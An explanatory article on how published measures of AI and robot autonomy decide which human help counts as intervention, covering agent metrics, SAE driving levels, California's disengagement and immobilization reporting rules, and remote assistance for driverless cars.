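# What counts as "without human intervention" in measures of AI and robot autonomy

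## What an autonomy figure counts

An autonomy figure is any published number or claim about how much a machine does without human help. Self-driving companies publish the miles their cars cover between takeovers by safety drivers. Robotics laboratories release videos of robots folding laundry with nobody at the controls, and software companies report how many minutes a coding agent works before it stops. (An agent is a language model with software that lets it do multi-step work, for instance by running programs or browsing the web.) Regulators, investors and researchers use such figures to compare systems and track progress.

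Autonomy figures are hard to compare because no machine works entirely without people. Somebody sets its task, switches it on and usually looks at the result. Whoever publishes a figure has to decide which of these steps count as intervention, and two publishers can decide differently about the same work.

### The parts of a figure

Every autonomy figure depends on four decisions: what the task is, which human acts to count, what quantity to count them over, and which runs to report. A run is one continuous attempt at the task, from start to stop.

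A household that wants to measure how independent its robot vacuum cleaner is has to make four choices. The first is the task, which might be cleaning an empty ground floor or one with three small children on it, and that choice may matter more than the make of the vacuum. The second is the exposure, the quantity over which help is counted, which could be hours of cleaning, square metres or completed floors. The third is a rule for which human acts count as help. Freeing the machine from a rug probably counts, but it is less clear whether moving a chair out of its way does. The fourth is which runs to include, such as every cleaning in March, only those after the household stopped using the vacuum in the playroom, or only the one it filmed.

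With those choices made, the arithmetic is simple:

intervention rate = counted interventions ÷ exposure

mean exposure between interventions = exposure ÷ counted interventions

Four rescues in 20 hours give 0.2 interventions an hour, or one every five hours on average. With no rescues, the rate is zero and the average time between interventions is undefined. The household can then report only that the vacuum ran for 20 hours without a counted intervention, which is a weaker claim than saying it never needs one.

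Research on AI agents uses the same fraction. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of the criteria and metrics that researchers apply to agents, gives two versions of a "human intervention rate". One averages a mark for human help over all tasks. If that mark is a yes or no, a task with one approval counts as much as a task with thirty. The other divides all interventions by all the steps the agent took, so an agent that splits the same job into twice as many steps halves its rate even though its supervisor does the same amount of work. Both versions count manual approvals, rollbacks and other corrective measures alike, so a one-click approval counts the same as undoing an hour's damage.

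### When human help enters

People can help before, during or after a run, and also just by being there. The household with the vacuum helps in all four ways.

| When | Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Preparation | Picking socks and cables off the floor |
| During the run | Takeover | Steering the vacuum out from under the sofa with the phone app |
| During the run | Advice | Marking a dark patch in the app as a rug, so that the vacuum will cross it |
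| During the run | Approval | Tapping "yes" when the app asks whether to clean the nursery |
| During the run | Reset | Untangling the brushes and putting the vacuum back on its dock |
| After the run | Selection | Showing visitors the one room that came out well |
| After the run | Checking | Looking under the table for crumbs |
| After the run | Rework | Sweeping the corner it missed |
| Throughout | Standby | Staying at home in case it gets stuck |

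If an intervention is a human action that changes what the system does during a run, only the middle rows count. Preparation, work done afterwards and standby are left out unless the publisher accounts for them separately. The rate is therefore easy to improve by shifting labour into these uncounted categories. A household that spends twenty minutes clearing the floor before each run will rescue its robot less often, but may well spend more time on cleaning than before.

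An autonomy figure also depends on where each run starts and ends. If the household ends a run at every rescue and then starts a new one, no run contains an intervention, and the help shows up only as shorter runs. Standby is even harder to see, because a person paid to watch costs the same on a day with no takeovers.

Which rows should count depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone estimating labour costs needs nearly all of them. Someone asking whether the machine can get past a chair leg by itself needs to count takeovers and advice, and to know whether anyone moved the chair beforehand. Selection doesn't reduce the labour in a run, but it changes what a reader can infer from the result.

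### Levels describe roles

Many publishers follow the old practice of giving a level of autonomy instead of a rate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The scale runs from a level where the human makes and carries out every decision to one where the computer acts by itself and informs the human only if it decides to.

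The best-known scale today is the one for cars, J3016, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an engineering association, bases the levels on the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time steering, braking, accelerating and watching of the road. At Level 0 a person does all of this. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature handles both, but at both levels the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system needs no such person within the conditions for which its makers designed it, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 removes the limit on conditions. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a one-page chart for the public, presents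 the underlying question as what the human in the driver's seat has to do.

An SAE level describes who is responsible for what, regardless of how often a person intervenes. SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", that they express the manufacturer's design intention, and that no complete set of tests could verify them. A Level 4 feature on a test vehicle remains Level 4 even though a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car still has the role of standing ready to take over. A feature that relies on a remote person to take over after a failure belongs at Level 3, however rarely that happens.

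Human help that falls short of driving does not change a vehicle's SAE automation level. SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which a person drives the vehicle from a distance, from remote assistance, in which the person sends advice while the vehicle's own system keeps driving. Staff could therefore advise the cars in one Level 4 fleet a hundred times as often as those in another, and both fleets would still be Level 4. The levels can't be averaged into a finer measure either, because SAE International treats them as names for distinct arrangements and rules out fractions such as 2.5. It also avoids the word "autonomous" for driving systems, partly because the word hides whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions. It considers a system with that dependence "cooperative".

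Scales for AI agents have the same limitation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their example keeps the agent, its tools and the request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI, the same at every level. At the operator level, the user plans the work and asks the agent for summaries or search terms. At the consultant level, the agent plans and carries out the research, and asks the user which literature to pursue. At the observer level, the user can only watch the activity log.

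These roles do determine which interventions are possible. At the consultant level, the user may have no way to take direct control, so a count of takeovers would be zero even if the user steered the whole project by message. But the role doesn't determine whether the user sends two messages or two hundred. And because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, human or AI, "without user involvement" doesn't mean the same thing as "without human intervention". An agent that answers to another AI program at every step has low autonomy on their scale even if no person is involved.

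A claim of "Level 3 autonomy" means little unless the publisher names the scale, because level numbers are not comparable across scales. Lassiter and Bent compare several scales, some ordered by what the agent can do, some by the agent's role and some by the user's role. In a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, the AI is a "consultant" at Level 2 and acts only when a human calls on it. Feng and colleagues use the same word at Level 3 for the human, while the agent leads.

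In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) make an actor's autonomy level depend on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, rather than treating it as a fixed property of the system. They define the level by four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start new tasks and to reorganise the collaboration. The same program may hold all four in a prototype but only the authority to carry out tasks in a regulated product. This is a sensible correction, but it still records who may decide without recording how often anyone had to make a decision.

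### An early attempt to measure independence

In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began sponsoring a working group that tried to quantify autonomy. After 17 workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) published the group's model for all types of robots and unmanned vehicles in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*. The model has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. They explain the need for all three with the example of a washing machine, which requires no human interaction during a wash cycle but which nobody would call highly autonomous. The rates discussed above likewise can't be interpreted without knowing the task.

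The group proposed several measures for the human-independence axis. The simplest is the share of mission time during which operators interact with the machine, from nearly 0 to 100 percent. The accompanying draft reference levels run from 0, for remote control, to 10, for interaction close to zero. Interaction takes up 6 to 35 percent of mission time at level 7, 36 to 65 percent at level 4, and 66 to 95 percent at level 1. Other measures covered human planning, the operator's workload, and how detailed the operator's commands are, from assigning a whole mission down to moving individual servos.

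Measuring the time spent on interventions instead of counting them can reverse a ranking. A robot that needs thirty two-second nudges a day takes up one minute of its operator's time, while a robot that needs a single half-hour rescue takes up thirty. The second robot looks far more independent by count but far less independent by time. Both measures are valid, but a publisher who reports only one has chosen for the reader which to use.

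ALFUS also shows how hard the counting rules are to define. Its measure of preparation is named as the ratio of human planning time to mission time, but Huang and colleagues describe it as the portion of the mission plan that a human generated in advance. An hour of planning for a ten-minute flight would score 600 percent under the first definition and at most 100 percent under the second. They list five human roles (supervisor, teammate, operator, mechanic or developer, and bystander) but count only the first three in the level of autonomy, so a mechanic's repairs do not affect it. They suggest dividing interaction time into acting, monitoring and other parts but leave the division for later work, so how to count standby staff was never settled.

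The group acknowledged that it had no guidelines for weighting the measures, so it used only weights of zero and one. It generally thought a single index would be too simple. One question from the workshops was whether an ant and a robot, both without an operator, have the same level of autonomy. Huang and colleagues accept that the two might get the same number, but say their contexts would differ too much for it to be a basis for comparison. According to NIST's record for the companion terminology volume, Huang's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (2004), the group later formed a subcommittee on performance measures within SAE, the association that defined the driving levels.

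### What a system could do and what it was left to do

Published figures often mix two meanings of "autonomy". The first is capability, or what a system could do without help. The second is exercised autonomy, or what people in fact left it to do alone. Lassiter and Bent use the first meaning when they describe autonomy as an agent's ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. A count of interventions in a working product measures exercised autonomy.

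Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. An agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, even if it is highly capable. A weak program may have a great deal if it runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised. The approvals in the first case reflect the developer's caution and are almost no evidence of whether the agent could have finished alone.

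Anthropic infers from usage data that existing models could work more autonomously than they do in practice. Among the longest-running sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, whereas better models alone would be expected to produce jumps at the releases. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on the extreme end of usage and does not isolate other changes, such as in users' trust or the length of the jobs they handed over. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the company also noted that autonomy in real use was far below what outside capability tests suggested, including those of the evaluation group METR.

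The intervention rate may fall because a system is good at the job, because the job is easy, or because people have stopped looking. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to measure autonomy separately from capability, with tests in which a user can work alongside the agent. Such tests could show how much involvement an agent asks for, but an agent that doesn't ask when it should would look more autonomous, so evaluators would also have to check its work.

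## Takeovers: how California defined a disengagement

In 2014, California began requiring companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report certain takeovers by their test drivers, which the state called disengagements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports every year, along with the companies' mileage. Dividing a company's mileage by its reported disengagements gives miles per disengagement, a measure of autonomy. In April 2026, the DMV replaced disengagements with other counts. Both the old rule and the new ones leave out many takeovers, though the omitted takeovers differ.

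### What the old rule counted

The old definition was in section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. Switching off the autonomous mode counted as a disengagement in three circumstances. The first was when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected". The second was when safe operation required the test driver to switch off the autonomous mode and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". The third, for cars with nobody at the wheel, was when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required deactivation.

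Many takeovers fit none of these clauses. A test driver who switches to manual to park at the end of a shift is not responding to a failure or a danger, so the company did not have to report the takeover. In less clear cases, the company had to judge whether each clause applied.

Section 227.50 did not define "failure", so a company applying the failure clause had to decide what counted as one. Suppose a car can't find a way past a double-parked van and hands control back to its driver. One company might log this as a failure of the planning software, while another might decide that the software worked as designed by handing over a situation it couldn't handle. The clause also referred to failures that were "detected", so a company could raise its own count by improving its cars' self-diagnosis, because they would then detect more faults.

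The safety clause covered only immediate takeovers that were necessary for safety, so taking over to give a passenger a smoother ride did not qualify. Necessity is harder to judge, because a test driver may have only a second to act and has good reason to act early, while an engineer with the recordings can decide a week later that the car would have been safe without the takeover. The rule did not specify whose judgement counted.

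The driverless clause applied only if someone or something switched the system off. A driverless car had not disengaged if it stopped in the road and waited with its system still running, or if it got past an obstacle with remote assistance. If a worker came out and drove the car away, the autonomous mode went off, but the company could still conclude that safety had not required turning it off.

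Reports were due on January 1 and covered the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company had to give the type of road, whether a driver was on board, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. It also had to describe the cause in plain language. The company listed the miles each vehicle had driven in autonomous mode each month. It did not have to mention the takeovers it had decided not to count, so readers could not tell what share of all takeovers it had reported.

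### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Whether a takeover falls under the safety clause depends on what would have happened if the driver had left the car alone. A company can try to find out in simulation. Engineers load the recorded scene, let the driving software continue from the moment the driver took over, and watch what the simulated car does. If it hits something or makes another serious error, the company reports a disengagement. Otherwise, the company classes the takeover as a precaution and doesn't report it.

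One reasonable argument for this filter is that companies want test drivers to take over early, so a count of every early takeover would partly measure how cautious the drivers are. A company that had to publish them all might also try to lower its count by telling drivers to wait a little longer, which would be dangerous.

But the filter replaces an actual event with a prediction by the company's own software. In the recording, a pedestrian may have stepped back because the human driver braked, so the simulation has to rely on a guess about what the pedestrian would have done otherwise. The company also chooses what counts as an error, which could be only collisions or could include near misses and missed stop signs. The filtered count therefore shows how often the company believes an intervention prevented an error, rather than how often people intervened.

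Counting only the takeovers that simulation confirms can greatly change the published figure. Suppose a company's drivers take over 200 times in 100,000 miles because they are worried about safety. If simulation confirms 20 of those takeovers, the company reports one disengagement every 5,000 miles. If it counted all 200, it would report one every 500 miles.

Google's report for 2015 shows where such a filter could apply. According to *Google's Own Robot Car Disengagement Report Shows Need for Driver Behind Wheel*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, the technology failed and handed control to the driver 272 times in 15 months, and a test driver "felt compelled to intervene" 69 times. (A company's first report could cover more than a year, because it ran from the date of the permit to November 30 of the following year.) These figures correspond to the failure clause and the safety clause,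 and together they make 341 disengagements, about four-fifths of them failures. A simulation of what would have happened next could affect which takeovers were included in the 69, but it has no obvious bearing on the 272, since a detected failure counted whether or not it would have led to harm. So 69 is the number of takeovers that Google judged to meet the rule, and its drivers may have felt compelled to intervene more often.

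### Why the figures did not rank companies

The reports for 2016 show how misleading the division can be. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements that year. Waymo, which Google's parent Alphabet had formed from the Google project, drove 635,868 miles, over 95 percent of the total, and reported 124 disengagements, or one every 5,128 miles. The other eight companies reported 2,454 disengagements in fewer than 33,500 miles, an average of less than 14 miles per disengagement. Ranked by these figures, Waymo's cars would be more than 370 times as independent as the rest.

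A gap that wide probably reflects some real difference, but the reports do not show how much. The companies drove on different roads, and a mile of empty freeway requires fewer decisions than a mile of city street. The rule required companies to give the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so readers could not compare the companies' disengagement rates on the same type of road.

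Companies also give their drivers different instructions. One may tell them to take over at the first doubt, while another tells them to let the car try to handle the situation. A company may also deliberately test its cars in difficult situations to find faults. The reports included none of this information.

Companies could also read the rule differently, and even informed descriptions of it varied. In *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017), Waymo wrote that disengagements occur when a driver takes manual control of a car in autonomous mode, which would include the switch at the end of a shift. IEEE Spectrum described them as cases where the driver had to take over quickly because of a failure or a suspected problem. Suspecting a problem is a looser test than the rule's, which required the takeover to be necessary for safety. A company that used the looser test would have reported more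 disengagements from the same driving.

In the most recent reports, nearly half of the test miles were driven without a test driver who could have taken over. In February 2026, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) reported that companies had driven over 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, puts the driverless part at 4.192 million miles. A statewide rate that divided all disengagements by all miles would mix two kinds of driving with different definitions of a disengagement. The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

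The 9 million miles also left out much of the driving. Companies did not have to report disengagements in cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Waymo, which has such a permit, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. Any of those miles that it drove under the deployment permit fell outside the disengagement reports. When a company moves a mature service to a deployment permit, the reports cover only its remaining test driving, so its reported disengagement rate could rise even as its cars improve.

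Tests on private roads, in other states and in simulation did not count either, nor did tests of systems below SAE Level 3. A company that classed its cars as Level 2 because they needed constant supervision had no disengagements to report, even if its drivers took over every mile.

### The dispute over the measure

Companies sometimes objected to disengagement figures, but in February 2017 Waymo presented that year's report as one indication of its progress, while describing disengagements as "a natural part of the testing process". Consumer Watchdog had used Google's earlier figures to argue the opposite. John Simpson, the group's privacy project director, asked how Google could propose a car without a steering wheel when its own tests showed so many failures and takeovers. The group also asked Google to release videos of the incidents and the technical data from just before them, which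 would have allowed outsiders to check how the company had classified them.

When the California DMV proposed revised rules in April 2025, it meant to keep disengagement reporting. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which summarises the comments it received, describes the industry as collectively opposed to expanding the requirement. Companies argued that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly with a test driver on board, and have the weakest link to safety of the measures under discussion. They also objected to the work of reporting harmless events. The department accepted these arguments and removed disengagement reporting from the draft.

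The objection is reasonable as far as safety is concerned. A count of takeovers makes a company with cautious drivers look worse, and a low count can mean that drivers were slow to act. But the department also claims that section 227.50, the rule it was replacing, required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", and the text of the rule contains no such requirement. A routine switch to manual, with no failure and no danger, met none of the rule's three clauses. A precautionary takeover met the safety clause only if the company accepted that safety had required it. In its February 2026 announcement, the department had described disengagements more narrowly, as takeovers "due to a technology failure or other concern".

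The department may be right about some of the reports, though not about the rule. Some companies may have filed takeovers they could have left out, either from caution or because they read the safety clause from the driver's point of view. If so, the definition was too loose, since it let some companies report precautionary takeovers and others leave them out. A stricter definition would have fixed this, as would requiring companies to report every takeover and sort them by cause.

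There was also a case for keeping the data, even where the rates were not comparable. The reports were a regular public record, in terms a layperson could follow, of what went wrong when a human was there to correct it. Readers could see whether a company's cars were having trouble with construction sites or rain. A trend within one company could also be informative, as long as its roads, instructions to drivers and interpretation of the rule stayed the same. Outsiders such as Consumer Watchdog could use a company's own figures to question its plans.

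### What the new rules count

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the approval of the new rules on April 28, 2026. Section 227.50 now covers hearings for companies that lose a permit or fail to get one. For cars with a test driver, section 227.56 of California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces disengagements with a new count. A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure".

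The phrase comes from the SAE standard, where it means a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the driving system from reliably doing its share of the driving "on a sustained basis". The definition includes situations that degrade or inhibit the system's performance. A takeover therefore counts only if the vehicle malfunctions and the test driver responds to the malfunction.

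Under the new rule, companies must report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how an event would have turned out. A company can no longer leave out a sensor failure by arguing that the car would have stayed safe anyway, but it still decides whether there was a malfunction.

That decision matters most when the hardware and software are working but the car makes a mistake. For example, a car might detect an oncoming truck, misjudge the gap and begin to turn in front of it, so that the test driver has to brake. This was clearly a disengagement under the old rule, because safety required the takeover. The new definition does not settle whether it still is. A company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and that the car could have gone on driving afterwards, while the department could reply that a system that misjudges gaps is not driving reliably. The list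 of causes that companies must choose from partly supports the department, because it includes the actions of other road users as well as software and hardware faults.

The department's explanation understates the problem. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* reports the industry's view that disengagements, system failures and immobilizations all capture similar scenarios, in which the driving system stops driving. In the example with the truck, the system keeps driving, badly, until a person overrides it. Such overrides are some of the most informative events in a test, but they are also the least certain to be included in the new count.

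The definition affects permits as well as statistics. To apply to test a light vehicle without a driver, a company must first drive 50,000 miles with a driver in the vehicle. It must also report its system failures from the previous year, with all the factors that contributed to them. If the company doesn't class misjudgements as malfunctions, the report will leave them out. The department can ask for more information, but it would need to know what was missing.

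### Stoppages in driverless cars

California has a separate count of vehicle immobilizations for driverless test cars. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane of a public road and cannot continue driving, so somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, either from the driver's seat or remotely. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV explains that "manual intervention" here means a person driving a car that has manual controls, or a remote driver driving one that doesn't. Advice from a remote assistant does not count as manual intervention.

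This count fills a gap in the old driverless clause, which covered deactivations required for safety and could leave out a car that had merely stopped. The California State Assembly notes that such stoppages had become common and that the department knew of them only from social media and news reports. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described unplanned stops that blocked lanes for minutes to hours, and it thought the public had reported only a fraction of them.

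The new definition also has limits. It sets no minimum length for a stop, so a two-minute stop counts if a worker then drives the car away, while a forty-minute stop doesn't if the car eventually moves off by itself. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The California State Assembly gives this as an example of immobilization but adds that the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot. Any that did so without a person driving them would not meet the definition. Nor would the cars that activists stopped in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods, if a passer-by removed the cone and the car drove on, because nobody retrieved or drove the car.

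The rules are unclear about remote assistance. Under the definition, a car that gets moving again on a remote assistant's advice has not had an immobilization. But companies must report how a car left the lane, and one of the options they can choose is "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". Some companies may report such stops and others may not, which would bring back the old problem of companies interpreting the rules differently.

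The table compares how the old and new rules treat some typical events. The answers for testing follow from the wording of the rules, and a company or the department might dispute the less certain ones.

| Event during testing | Old rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Driver switches to manual at the end of a shift | Not counted | Not counted |
| Driver takes over as a precaution, with no malfunction | Depends on whether the company thinks safety required it | Not counted |
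| Another motorist swerves and the driver has to take over, with no malfunction | Counted | Not counted |
| Car misjudges a gap and the driver prevents a crash | Counted | Depends on whether the misjudgement is a malfunction |
| Car meets weather it was not designed for and the driver has to take over at once | Counted | Not counted unless something malfunctions |
| Sensor failure stops the car driving reliably and the driver takes over | Counted | Counted, whatever a simulation predicts |
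| Tyre failure stops the system driving reliably and the driver takes over | Counted if safety required it | Counted |
| Driverless car gets stuck in a lane and a worker drives it away | Counted only if safety required deactivation | Counted |
| Driverless car gets stuck in a parking bay and a worker drives it away | Counted only if safety required deactivation | Not counted |
| Driverless car waits in a lane, then continues on remote advice | Not counted | Not counted by the definition, though the report has a category for it |

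The DMV's definition of a fallback, the response that brings a car to safety or hands it to a person, covers both system failures and cases where a car leaves the conditions it was designed for, such as certain weather. The duty to report covers only system failures. Companies also don't have to report a malfunction if a car with a test driver on board stops itself before the driver acts. One sentence of section 227.56 requires them to report "all" system failures, but the DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the requirement applies only if the test driver takes over or performs the fallback.

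The new rules do improve the mileage figures. Companies must report miles driven with a test driver separately from miles driven without one, so a reader can calculate takeovers per mile for the first and immobilizations per mile for the second. According to the California State Assembly, companies with deployment permits must also report system failures, immobilizations and miles, all of which were missing for deployed cars under the old rules. A parallel *Order to Adopt* from the California DMV requires companies applying for a deployment permit to submit twelve months of records, covering system failures for Level 3 cars and immobilizations for Levels 4 and 5.

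The public may see less detail than the state does. Companies can mark parts of their submissions as confidential business information and supply a redacted version, which may be open to disclosure under the state's public records law.

### The change of dates

Companies must now report on test vehicles monthly instead of annually. Each report is due on the fifteenth of the following month, or on the next business day if the fifteenth isn't one. A company with no system failures or immobilizations must report that too. The monthly requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect. If they took effect on the day they were approved, it began on August 26, 2026, and September was the first full month.

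Under the old timetable, the next annual report would have covered December 2025 to November 2026 and been due on January 1, 2027. The reporting sections of the new rules do not provide for a last annual report, and in June 2026 the California State Assembly stated that companies would no longer have to file disengagement reports. The reports published in February 2026 therefore appear to have been the last. If so, no public count of takeovers is required for the nearly nine months from December 1, 2025 to August 25, 2026. A company's figures could look better after the gap because its cars improved or only because the definition changed.

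## Remote advisers, on-board monitors and recovery crews in driverless vehicles

A driverless car has no test driver to take over, but people still help it. Some advise it from an office, others ride in it or follow behind, and a crew may drive out to collect it when it gets stuck. Public records cover little of this work. California's new immobilization count, for instance, is defined to exclude cars that start moving again after remote advice.

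Most companies insist that their remote staff only advise, which the SAE standard calls remote assistance, and never drive remotely. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora designed its driverless trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely. This document is one of seven replies that self-driving companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked who helps their vehicles and how.

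### How a request works

Waymo's blog post *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. The company's reply to Markey, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes the process in more detail.

Suppose a Waymo car approaches a street that a removal truck has half blocked. The driving software sends a request for advice. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on, because Waymo treats the extra opinion as a safety measure. Waymo's system then matches the request with an available agent certified for that type of question.

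The car keeps control while the agent looks at the scene. Its own system continues to make decisions from sensor data, and Waymo states that the system resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. Agents take seconds to answer on average. Network delay is only a small part of that time, with a one-way median of about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines.

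A remote agent may only have to check whether the car is empty or clean, or may suggest a path around a truck. The driving system then accepts, delays or rejects the advice. In one Waymo video, a car delays a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to ride through the space. The agent then returns to a pool and may help a different car next.

This process could produce four counts: requests sent, requests answered, answers accepted, and answers that changed what the car did. Suppose a fleet drives 5,000 miles and sends 1,000 requests. The cars resolve 800 of them before anyone replies. Agents answer the other 200, the cars accept 180 of the answers, and 60 of those change the manoeuvre the car had planned. On average, the fleet requests help every 5 miles, but advice changes its driving only about every 83 miles. If an intervention is a human action that changes what the system does,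 only those 60 answers count, although the company has to employ enough agents for all the requests that reach them.

A request may also mean something different at each company. A Motional car stops safely and sends a proposed plan, which an agent approves or replaces, for instance with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's agents do not watch cars between requests, whereas Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet and give guidance when a vehicle requests it. Motional says it does not use remote assistance operators, but it describes "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents who do much the same job.

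### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla is the exception among the seven. According to its reply, remote operators can, for example, change a car's path or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, and as a last resort they can drive it. They may take direct control only at 2 mph or less, and may drive at up to 10 mph if the car's own system grants access. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can promptly move a badly placed car that would otherwise have to wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee.

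Remote driving can therefore replace sending a crew to recover a stuck car. A company that forbids remote driving may have to send crews more often, which would make its cars look less autonomous in a count of recoveries even if they got stuck no more often than other companies' cars. The same company would record no remote takeovers, so its cars would look fully autonomous by that measure.

Tesla's remote operators had crashed its robotaxis three times by July 2026, according to Electrek (2026). In July 2025 an operator drove one over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both speeds were within Tesla's limit. The third crash was in Houston, and for the first time Tesla named a remote operator as the driver in its report to the federal government.

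In the first two crashes, Tesla also had a safety monitor in the car, and it was the monitor who called for remote help, although Tesla told Markey that it uses remote assistance only when the driving system or a rider requests it. According to Tesla's incident reports, which EVWire reproduces, the monitor in January wanted help with navigation, and the remote operator took over once the car had stopped. A count based only on requests from the driving system would miss both events.

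Waymo says it has never used remote driving. However, it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla's nudge is similar, and Tesla also lists it separately from direct control. Both companies therefore have a way for a remote person to move a car a few metres that they don't call remote driving.

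### The Markey inquiry

On February 3, 2026, Markey sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one question, Markey (2026) asked how often remote sessions occurred, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. With both numbers, a reader could have distinguished requests from interventions.

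None of the companies disclosed how often its staff help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The table shows what they wrote instead.

| Company | Can remote staff drive? | Reply on how often they help |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | The frequency "varies" |
| May Mobility | No | Confidential, constantly changing and not comparable |
| Motional | No | No rate, but a breakdown for one type of request |
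| Nuro | No | No figure; cites security, privacy and proprietary information |
| Tesla | Yes, at low speed | Leaves the question out; cites trade secrets in general |
| Waymo | No | Confidential and not material; the rate per mile has fallen |
| Zoox | No | No figure |

The companies most often cited confidentiality as their reason for withholding the numbers. Waymo argues that the numbers would give competitors insight into its engineering progress. That is probably true, but the public also has reason to want that insight.

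Waymo also argues that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance" of its driving system, because the cars resolve so many requests themselves. This is a fair objection to a bare count, but not to the second number Markey asked for, the proportion of requests that altered the driving plan, which would have excluded the harmless ones. In the same answer, Waymo cites a material fall in requests per mile as a sign of improvement, but gives no figures for that either.

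May Mobility objects that companies do not measure remote assistance in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. The disengagement reports had the same problem. Publishing the definition along with each number would let readers judge how comparable the figures are.

Motional gave the only related statistic. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. Motional presents this as progress, and it may well be, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased. If the cars had made 100 requests in 2022 and 1,500 over the same distance in 2026, both shares would amount to 90 obstacle requests.

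Phil Koopman has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years and is a critic of the industry's account of remote assistance. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, he warns that measuring how often cars ask for help is bad for safety if it pressures companies to reduce the number. A car also makes no request when it fails to recognise a dangerous situation, and he attributes many robotaxi incidents to this failure. A published request rate would need a record of incidents beside it, because otherwise the least cautious fleet could look the most capable.

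Markey's letter also cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day, although Waymo reported 21 disengagements in California for all of 2020. The letter calls the reason for the discrepancy unclear. The state's definition of a disengagement left out routine help, which may explain part of the gap, but without a log of what the operator did each time, nobody outside the company can tell how much.

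Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that after the replies to the inquiry, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance and was working on legislation.

### Wrong advice at a school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it came towards a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so the law required traffic to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates crashes, describes how the car passed the bus.

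The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car set off again, passing the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and there was no crash. The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

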